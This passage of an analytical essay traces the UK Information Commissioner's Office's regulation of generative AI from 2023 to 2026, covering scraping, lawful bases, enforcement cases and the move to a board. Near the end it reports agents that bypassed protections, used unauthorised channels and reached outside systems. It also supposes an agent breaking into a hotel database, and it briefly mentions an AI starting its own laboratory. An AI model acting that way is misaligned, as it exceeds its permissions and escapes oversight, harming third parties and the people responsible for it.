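3. Have you prepared a data protection impact assessment?
4. How will you ensure transparency?
5. How will you mitigate security risks?
6. How will you limit unnecessary processing?
7. How will you comply with people's requests to exercise their rights?
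8. Will you use generative AI to make solely automated decisions?

All of the questions came from existing law, and a lender training a credit model would have had to answer them too. Euronews (2023) reported Almond as saying that considering these duties from the outset "isn't optional". He also said the ICO would ask the questions itself and act against organisations that broke the law, but he did not say which answers would be good enough. The first question was especially awkward for companies that had trained models on much of the public web, and the ICO did not settle its answer until December 2024.

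In June 2023 Almond spoke at a Politico event. The ICO's *Don't be blind to AI risks in rush to see opportunity* (2023) mentions research suggesting that generative AI might become a £1 trillion market within a decade, but Almond wanted businesses to look at the risks as well. The ICO promised to check whether businesses had dealt with those risks before launch. JD Supra's *Your 2023 Wrapped* (2023) took this as a signal that the ICO would intervene against those that had not. The ICO was already questioning Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat.

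### Edwards's case for the existing law

Edwards made his general argument in December 2023 at a summit held by TechUK, the industry body that Denham had addressed six years earlier. Edwards (2023) worried that people would give up on AI if they didn't trust it, and said that 2024 "cannot be the year that consumers lose trust in AI". He told companies that breaking data protection law "will not be profitable", because the ICO would seek fines to match the gains and could order a company to delete everything it had gathered, as it had done with Clearview. Clearview was a weak example, since the First-tier Tribunal had ruled against him in that case two months before and he was still seeking permission to appeal.

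He also said, as Almond had told a House of Lords committee, that companies that build AI models and companies that deploy them both handle personal data, so the ICO can act at any stage. If it deals with bias in a model early, the bias does not reach everyone who builds on that model.

In his February 2024 speech, *John Edwards speaks at IAPP's Data Protection Intensive UK*, Edwards (2024) told privacy professionals that developers must comply with the UK GDPR's principles when they build any generative AI model. He also asked when scraping data for training was lawful and what accuracy meant for such a model. His office was still consulting on what the law required.

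The May 2024 speech, *No regulatory wild west*, was the most confident. Edwards (2024) said there was "no regulatory gap between the digital world and the real world" and argued that digital products had checks and balances, just as medicines and aircraft do. But a drug company needs approval before it can sell a medicine, whereas an AI developer assesses its own risks and has to consult the regulator only if a high risk remains.

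Like Denham's similar claim, the argument does not cover dangers that involve no personal data, such as an AI system that learns to start its own biological laboratory, a fear Edwards had mentioned in December. He was more convincing when he observed that all five of the government's principles for AI correspond to data protection principles, so a company that took the UK GDPR seriously would already have done much of what ministers wanted.

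Edwards wanted the ICO to stop being "the regulator of no" and to tell companies how to do things. Besides the sandbox, the ICO now offered an Innovation Advice service that answered questions within 10 to 15 working days. One law firm asked the service how it could use generative AI to draft replies to clients.

His remark that the UK GDPR is the UK's AI regulation fairly summarises this argument, but it does not appear in the published text of any of these three speeches, and it is unclear when or where he made it.

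### The consultation on generative AI

In January 2024 the ICO began a consultation that Almond said would help "provide industry with certainty", as Say (2024) reported in *ICO launches consultation series on generative AI*. It came out in five parts, each on a different question:

- Which lawful basis can developers use to train models on personal data scraped from the web?
- How specific must they be about their purpose when a model has many possible uses?
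- How accurate must training data and outputs be?
- How can people exercise their rights over data used in a model?
- Who is the controller when one company builds a model and another deploys it?

The ICO (2024) published its conclusions in December, after 192 organisations and 22 members of the public responded. Most responses came from the creative industries, trade bodies, technology companies and law firms. The ICO kept its positions on purpose, accuracy and controllers. For instance, it still held that building a model and building a product on it are separate purposes that each need their own justification.

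The ICO changed its position on scraping even though 61% of those who answered the survey on that topic had agreed with its first analysis. It had initially thought most generative AI training probably needed the volume of data that scraping provides. Respondents from the creative industries argued that developers could license data from publishers instead. The ICO accepted that alternatives might exist and now expected developers to show why they couldn't use them.

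The second change concerned people's rights. The ICO said controllers must design their systems from the start to respect the data protection principles, which would make it easier to handle requests. Some developers hoped to rely on Article 11 of the UK GDPR, which relaxes certain duties when an organisation cannot identify the people in its data. The ICO said these developers would have to demonstrate that they could not identify people, and let people supply extra information to help identify them.

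The ICO also rejected common excuses from developers. It said that those who picked up personal data only incidentally were still processing it, and that people did not necessarily expect a practice just because it was widespread in the industry.

### Testing a scraped dataset

Suppose a developer wants to train a chatbot on posts from an old internet forum, including one in which a woman describes her divorce under her own name. The developer needs a lawful basis, and on the ICO's analysis five of the six are unavailable. The woman cannot realistically have consented, because she had no contact with the developer and could not have foreseen this use. She probably couldn't withdraw consent later either, unless the developer retrained the model at great expense. She has no contract with the developer, no law requires it to scrape her post, nobody's life depends on it, and training a commercial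 model is not a public task.

That leaves legitimate interests, for which the developer must pass three tests:

1. **Purpose.** The developer must define a specific interest and provide evidence of the likely benefits. It cannot assume that a model is good for society because it is innovative.
2. **Necessity.** It must show that it could not reasonably achieve its purpose without scraping. If it could license suitable text from a publisher that had collected personal data openly, it fails. Developers argue that only scraping supplies enough varied text, and the ICO regards the question as unsettled.
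3. **Balancing.** Her interests and rights must not override the developer's interest. She doesn't know that the company has her post, so she cannot object, and this counts heavily against it. Clear information about what it collected would help, as would safeguards that it has tested.

The ICO includes financial harm in the balancing test, and gives the example of a fashion model who loses work because someone has used generative AI to create a digital copy of her. Some developers release their AI models for others to build on and rely on licence terms to prevent misuse. They must make sure that these terms contain real data protection requirements and that users follow them.

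If the post also mentions an illness, the developer must meet a further legal condition, because health information is special category data. This applies even if the developer did not mean to collect it.

Few developers could be confident of passing the balancing test. The ICO had received little evidence that the proposed safeguards worked, and it knew that many developers were not meeting their basic duty to tell people about scraped data. One could conclude that much of the existing training was unlawful, but the ICO said only that developers "may struggle" with the test and urged them to be more transparent. Developers could now see what they had to prove but still couldn't tell whether their training was lawful, so they had less certainty than Edwards had promised.

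### Snap, Serco Leisure, LinkedIn and Meta

Snap's chatbot, My AI, was the first serious test of Almond's questions. It ran on technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. When a user asked a question, Snap sent it to OpenAI with some earlier questions and details such as whether the user was aged 13 to 17, according to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024). If Snap detected that the user might want to buy something, it also shared the query with Microsoft, which generated an advert.

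Snap launched My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all UK users on 19 April. Snap met the ICO the next day. The ICO asked for Snap's answers to the eight questions, and later for its impact assessment. Snap offered the answers but was "not minded" to share the assessment, so the ICO issued a formal demand and eventually obtained four versions of it.

On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued Snap with a preliminary enforcement notice over My AI. It provisionally concluded that Snap had failed to assess several risks properly, including advertising aimed at teenagers and the sensitive information people might reveal to a chatbot. A final notice on those terms would have required Snap to stop using UK users' data for My AI until the ICO had approved a new assessment.

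Snap produced a fifth version that November, with much more detail on the risks to teenagers. The ICO accepted it and closed the case in May 2024. It also accepted a signed witness statement that the earlier versions had mistakenly recorded a high remaining risk to 13- to 17-year-olds. If that risk had been real, Snap would have had to consult the ICO before launch.

Almond called the investigation "a warning shot for industry" in the ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024). But Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons told Out-Law News that Snap had satisfied the ICO by engaging with it. The case forced a large company to think harder about its product. However, the law requires an adequate assessment before launch, and the assessment the ICO approved came nine months after launch. Like the Royal Free, Snap corrected its paperwork afterwards and paid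 nothing. The ICO made no findings on whether My AI complied with the rest of the law.

Edwards later said the ICO had intervened when Snap offered the chatbot "to children under 13", but the decision was about the risks to users aged 13 to 17.

The ICO was firmer with Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres. The company used facial recognition and other biometric technology to record when staff arrived and left, and based their pay on the records. In his February 2024 speech, Edwards said the company had not clearly offered them another way to clock in. Employees could hardly refuse, so their consent was invalid, and the scanning was neither necessary nor proportionate. The ICO issued an enforcement notice. This was a much easier case than one about a chatbot, because the ICO could identify the workers, the harm and an obvious alternative such as a swipe card.

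The ICO relied on persuasion with LinkedIn and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Both companies paused training AI on UK users' data in 2024 after the ICO raised concerns, although Meta resumed within months. According to the ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), these and other changes, some involving Microsoft, made products more transparent and secure or stopped the use of data until companies could meet their legal obligations. The ICO estimates that 18 million people in the UK use AI and says they will benefit.

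That figure counts AI users and does not measure how much the changes benefited them. Many of the 18 million may never have used the products concerned. The figure also excludes people who avoid AI but have a Facebook account, who had as much to gain as anyone from a pause in training on their posts.

Robert Bateman, who presents a privacy podcast, has asked whether the ICO under Edwards was really "innovation-friendly" or "just inconsistently interventionist". The ICO fined Clearview, issued a binding order against Serco Leisure, and gave Snap, LinkedIn and Meta a chance to fix the problem. The last approach is defensible, because a pause protects people at once and Clearview still hasn't paid its fine. But a pause agreed with one company sets no precedent for the next, whereas the Clearview litigation has produced a binding ruling on which foreign companies the law covers, though the Court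 of Appeal could still overturn it.

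## Growth, enforcement and the end of the single Commissioner, 2025–2026

In January 2025, a month after the ICO published its conclusions on generative AI, Edwards sent the Prime Minister a set of commitments on economic growth. The ICO said AI could add £47 billion a year to the UK economy and that it hoped to give businesses the certainty to invest, according to JD Supra's *ICO publishes response to Government with regulatory proposals for AI*. The ICO supported a statutory code of practice on AI, and promised to help the government introduce AI across the public sector and to make it quicker and easier to send personal data abroad.

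The £47 billion is an estimate of what AI as a whole might add. Clearer data protection rules could account for only part of that, and only if unclear rules had been holding companies back. Edwards had some reason to think they had, since organisations had asked him for clarity on his listening tour, but the share due to clearer rules is much harder to estimate.

Almond took a similar line on the government's AI Action Plan, which aimed to speed up the use of AI across the economy. In the ICO's *Statement in response to AI Action Plan* (2025), he welcomed the plan and called data protection "essential to realising this opportunity", because the public had to be able to trust AI. He offered companies the ICO's guidance, its sandbox and a joint advice service with other regulators. The statement did not name any risks of AI, although in 2023 he had urged businesses to look at the risks as well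 as the opportunities.

In a February 2026 update on its growth commitments, the ICO promised new guidance on purpose limitation, the rule that restricts the reuse of data for new purposes (Slaughter and May, *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth*). It also promised to make its enforcement more predictable by updating its published procedures.

### The AI and biometrics strategy

Edwards launched the ICO's AI and biometrics strategy in Parliament on 5 June 2025, at an event marking the office's fortieth anniversary. The ICO's *People must trust their information is protected in the age of AI* (2025) says that it chose uses of the technology that were already common and might benefit people, but that caused the most concern and could do serious harm if misused. It planned to:

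- review automated decision-making in recruitment, and work with government departments that had adopted it early, such as the Department for Work and Pensions
- audit police forces' use of facial recognition and write guidance on it
- set clear expectations for the use of personal data to train foundation models
- develop a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making
- study new risks, especially from agentic AI

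The ICO had surveyed the public on some of these uses, and 54% of respondents were concerned that police facial recognition would infringe their right to privacy. People also wanted to know exactly when and how AI systems affected them.

In his launch speech, *John Edwards speaks at ICO’s event with the AI APPG in Parliament*, Edwards (2025) said that "reckless applications" of new technologies threatened public trust, rather than the technologies themselves. He promised to increase scrutiny of AI and make compliance easier. He warned that the ICO's focus might shift as new risks emerged, and said it had recently asked Meta to review its plans to train generative AI on Facebook and Instagram data.

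The ICO kept several of these promises. It published a report on agentic AI in January 2026, draft guidance on automated decision-making in March and its expectations for foundation models in October. The statutory code is taking longer and remains unpublished in December. Courts must take a statutory code into account where it is relevant, so the code should give companies more certainty than ordinary guidance does. Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* gave 2026 as the expected date, but in May the ICO still listed the code's development as future work. Privacy Laws & Business's *UK Report November 2026* (2026) includes an article on what to expect from the code.

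That is eighteen months after Edwards announced it and almost two years after he recommended one to the Prime Minister. In the meantime, companies have had to rely on non-binding guidance when making decisions about generative AI.

### The dispute over enforcement

Critics thought the ICO needed to punish more organisations rather than write more guidance. Among other things, they objected to Edwards's policy of fining public bodies less often and relying more on reprimands. In late 2025 civil society groups called for a parliamentary inquiry into the ICO.

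The policy on public bodies is defensible, because a fine on a hospital takes money from a service that patients need and largely moves it from one public budget to another. But patients and benefit claimants usually can't switch to another provider, so a public body may have less to fear from bad publicity than a company does. The policy matters for AI because two of the strategy's priorities, police facial recognition and automated decisions in government, concern public bodies, which the ICO was least inclined to fine.

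The second criticism was that the ICO did too little for individuals. By June 2026 it faced a threat of legal action for allegedly "ignoring" thousands of data protection complaints. Critics compared its new way of sorting them to a "digital bin", according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026).

The ICO issued eight fines and two enforcement notices in 2025/26, few compared with the tens of thousands of complaints it received, which gives the critics some support. But the year was still a relatively active one. Bishop and colleagues describe an "uptick" in enforcement, though they can't tell whether the ICO changed its approach or several investigations happened to finish in the same year. The cases they single out concern security and children's data, not AI. They range from the Reddit fine to an £18,000 fine on Birthlink, a Scottish charity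 that had failed to protect paper records.

Edwards answered his critics in a speech to privacy professionals on 25 February 2026, arguing mainly that the ICO could not do everything people asked of it. He said complaints had risen from over 40,000 in 2024/25 to 66,000 in 2025/26, with more than a month of the year left, and he did not think it "sustainable or responsible" to increase resources at the same rate. Some people wanted him to investigate every reported data breach, or to spend more on guidance for businesses. Someone at a recent select committee hearing had suggested that the ICO audit every government cloud storage contract.

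Edwards called these "all valid arguments" but said he had to choose between them and answer for the choice. He had chosen to focus on AI and biometrics, children's privacy and online tracking, and preferred work that raised standards across a whole sector. That often meant approaching companies before their products caused harm. He still defended fines and court cases, and had fined Reddit £14 million the day before, but he had learned from the long dispute with Clearview AI how slowly litigation produces answers.

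Edwards's best example was children's privacy. The ICO had a code for online services, negotiated changes with platforms and backed this with fines for companies such as TikTok that misused children's data. Edwards said this had improved privacy for up to 11 million children, with better default settings and less targeted advertising on some of the largest platforms. The ICO had achieved much less in generative AI, where it had published its position and persuaded companies to change products but had not fined a developer of a large language model.

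Edwards was right that a regulator with a fixed budget can't match its staff to a caseload that nearly doubles in a year, but this doesn't show that early engagement is the best use of that budget. The benefits of engagement are hard to check, because outsiders rarely know what a company would have done without it. A regulator can also learn from complaints which systems are harming people, and the ICO risks losing that information if it sorts them too quickly. The rise in complaints also does little to justify the policy on public bodies, since the ICO could investigate the same number of cases and still end more of them with a fine.

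### The investigation into Grok

The ICO took a harder line with Grok, the chatbot and image generator made by Elon Musk's xAI. By February 2026 it was investigating whether Grok could use personal data to produce harmful sexualised content. Data protection law can apply to such images even though they are fake. If someone uploads a photograph of a woman and asks for a sexualised version, the system processes her personal data, and the result may identify her.

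The ICO opened formal investigations into X.AI LLC and X Internet Unlimited Company, which operates the social network X. Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, reports that the investigations cover both images and video. In his February speech, Edwards cited Grok as an example of a risk that the ICO could not have predicted and had to respond to quickly.

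In October 2026, more than seven months after that speech, the investigation was still under way and the regulator had not announced a finding or a penalty. The investigation is probably the most important current test of whether the regulator will use its stronger powers on a generative AI company, because the potential harm is serious and easy to understand, and the people in the images never agreed to take part.

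### From one Commissioner to a board

In the same speech, Edwards introduced himself as the chair of the board that would soon replace the single Commissioner. He stepped back from his duties the next day. That month the ICO had commissioned an independent investigation into concerns about his conduct at work, which finished in June. Edwards resigned on 19 June after the investigator found a "case to answer". He accepted that he had sometimes "exercised poor judgement" and made inappropriate attempts at humour that caused offence, according to Civil Service World's *John Edwards resigns as information commissioner after investigation finds 'case to answer'* (2026). No previous Commissioner had resigned in the office's forty-year history, according to Stan's *UK's top data and AI regulator quits in a historic first* (2026).

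Edwards's absence exposed a practical weakness of giving one person all the powers. Paul Arnold, the chief executive, did not take on the Commissioner's reserved powers until 10 June, fifteen weeks after Edwards stepped back.

The Information Commission took over on 30 September 2026 with the same powers and duties. Its executive and non-executive members share responsibility for decisions. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport lists the seven non-executives as Laurie Benson, Maggie Carver, Stephen Cohen, Sukhvinder Kaur-Stubbs, Gary Kildare, Scott McPherson and Hilary Newiss. McPherson had been a director general in four government departments, according to Civil Service World's *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs* (2026).

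Arnold leads the Commission as interim chief executive, and it has a deputy chair. The government was still recruiting a chair at the handover and does not appear to have named one since. On 26 November the government described the board as the seven non-executives and Arnold. The Commission is therefore making its first decisions on AI without a permanent chief executive and, it appears, without a chair.

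The government launched a review of the Commission's culture, accountability and governance the same day. The earlier investigation had covered only Edwards's conduct. Karon Monaghan KC, an equality and employment barrister, will examine how staff raise concerns and how managers respond. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026), she will also examine the Commission's relationship with the department. The department expects the report in the first quarter of 2027 and has promised to publish the findings.

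### The plan for ministers

The ICO's work on AI continued while Edwards was away. In January 2026 the Technology Secretary and the Business Secretary had jointly asked him to produce a plan by the end of May to enable "safe AI-powered innovation". The ICO (2026) published its response on 29 May, three weeks before he resigned.

The ICO's priorities for the next twelve months were the code of practice, guidance on agentic AI and help for consumers as AI services become more personalised. It also promised a new AI strategy in the following months. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27* describes a planned guide to help the public decide how online AI tools may use their data, and a planned resource to help small businesses and public bodies check a supplier's data protection before they sign a contract for ready-made AI services. Councils and small firms can rarely inspect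 a large developer's model themselves, so the resource could be more useful to them than another general statement of the law.

The plan closely resembled the 2025 strategy, and ministers had asked the ICO to build on its earlier growth commitments. The ICO remained legally independent, and the letter from two ministers was not an order. But ministers had chosen the subject and the deadline, and answering them took up some of the limited staff time Edwards had described in February.

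### What ten developers agreed to change

On 8 October 2026, eight days after the handover, the Information Commission, which much of the press still called the ICO, reported on its work with developers of foundation models. According to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026), the Commission had chosen 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data.

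Press accounts differ on when this work began. Stan writes that the ICO set up the supervision programme in 2025 but also refers to "two years of scrutiny". The 2025 date fits the June 2025 strategy, which made foundation models a priority. The longer period probably includes the ICO's discussions with Meta and LinkedIn in 2024, before it had a formal programme.

Ten of the 11 companies had changed their practices or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, when it opened the formal investigation into Grok.

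The ICO wanted developers to identify a lawful basis for training on personal data, tell people about it in a meaningful way, let them exercise their rights and show that their safeguards materially reduced the risks. It had made much the same demands in 2024, but it now had commitments from individual companies and said it was monitoring whether they kept them.

Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who have never used its products but whose data it may hold, to explain each purpose for which it uses personal data when developing a model. Apple said it would add details of its purposes, safety measures and filters to its privacy documents and its legitimate interests assessment, the written record of how it weighs its interests against people's rights.

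Changes like these would somewhat help a person whose old forum posts ended up in a training set. She could learn why a company wanted her data and might find it easier to object. However, better documents don't remove her posts from a model or show that the company was entitled to collect them. Some of the ten had only promised changes, so the exercise's value depends partly on whether the Commission follows up.

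The regulator also acknowledged that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with UK data protection law, and said it was raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government. Edwards had argued for years that the existing law was adequate for AI. The Commission still applies that law, but it now says industry, regulators and government will have to work together to solve the problem.

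Special category data, such as health information, is the clearest example. A developer that scrapes much of the web will almost certainly collect some, and none of the extra legal conditions for using it neatly fits the training of a general model, as Jameson explains in *Mind the gap*. Filters help, but a developer can't always know in advance what it will collect.

The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's regulators, has suggested a partial way out in draft guidelines. It would sometimes exempt sensitive data that a developer collected incidentally, if four conditions were met:

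- The processing resembles what a search engine does.
- The developer did not mean to collect the data.
- It was genuinely difficult to know in advance that the data would be included.
- The developer takes steps to stop the data spreading.

Jameson, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, finds UK and EU expectations broadly similar except on special category data. A company that trains one model for both markets may therefore need two legal explanations for the same dataset.

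The Commission's report also considers whether a trained model can itself contain personal data. If it can, a developer may have duties towards people in the training data for as long as it keeps or distributes the model, even after deleting the dataset. The question is practical because outsiders can reportedly extract training data from models. The regulator warned that such data might include email signatures, passwords and the keys that give software access to other systems.

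### Responsibility for AI agents

Agents raise a different problem because they can gather and use new personal data after a company has finished training the model. For example, Edwards said in his June 2025 speech that generative AI can write a shopping list, but an agent might place the order online using the customer's identity and payment details.

William Malcolm, who succeeded Almond, developed the point when the ICO published its 68-page report on agentic AI in January 2026. He expected personal agents to buy goods, book flights and help with household finances, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO launches report, unveils plans to foster responsible agentic AI*. Because these agents could handle vast amounts of personal information, he wanted developers and the organisations using them to build in transparency, security and legal compliance from the start.

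By October the regulator was also looking at reports of agents that had bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and reached outside systems such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. Richard Nevinson, the director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

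This is a sensible starting point, because companies that could avoid liability by giving software more freedom would have a reason to supervise it less. But Nevinson's position doesn't settle which organisation should be responsible for the agent. Suppose a travel firm uses another company's agent to book hotels, and the agent breaks into a hotel's database to find a cheaper room. The travel firm chose the task and the developer designed the safeguards, but neither decided to collect the hotel's guest records, so it is hard to say which of them is the controller.

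The Commission asked for evidence on how organisations manage such risks, with a deadline of 20 November 2026, and will use the responses in its guidance and the statutory code. It also made personalised chatbots a priority, including those designed for role-play and companionship.

Poireault reports that the regulator will keep working with developers that "engage constructively", but will intervene if organisations expose people to avoidable harm or go ahead without adequate safeguards. These criteria are general, so a company can't easily tell how far engaging with the regulator will protect it if its safeguards fail.
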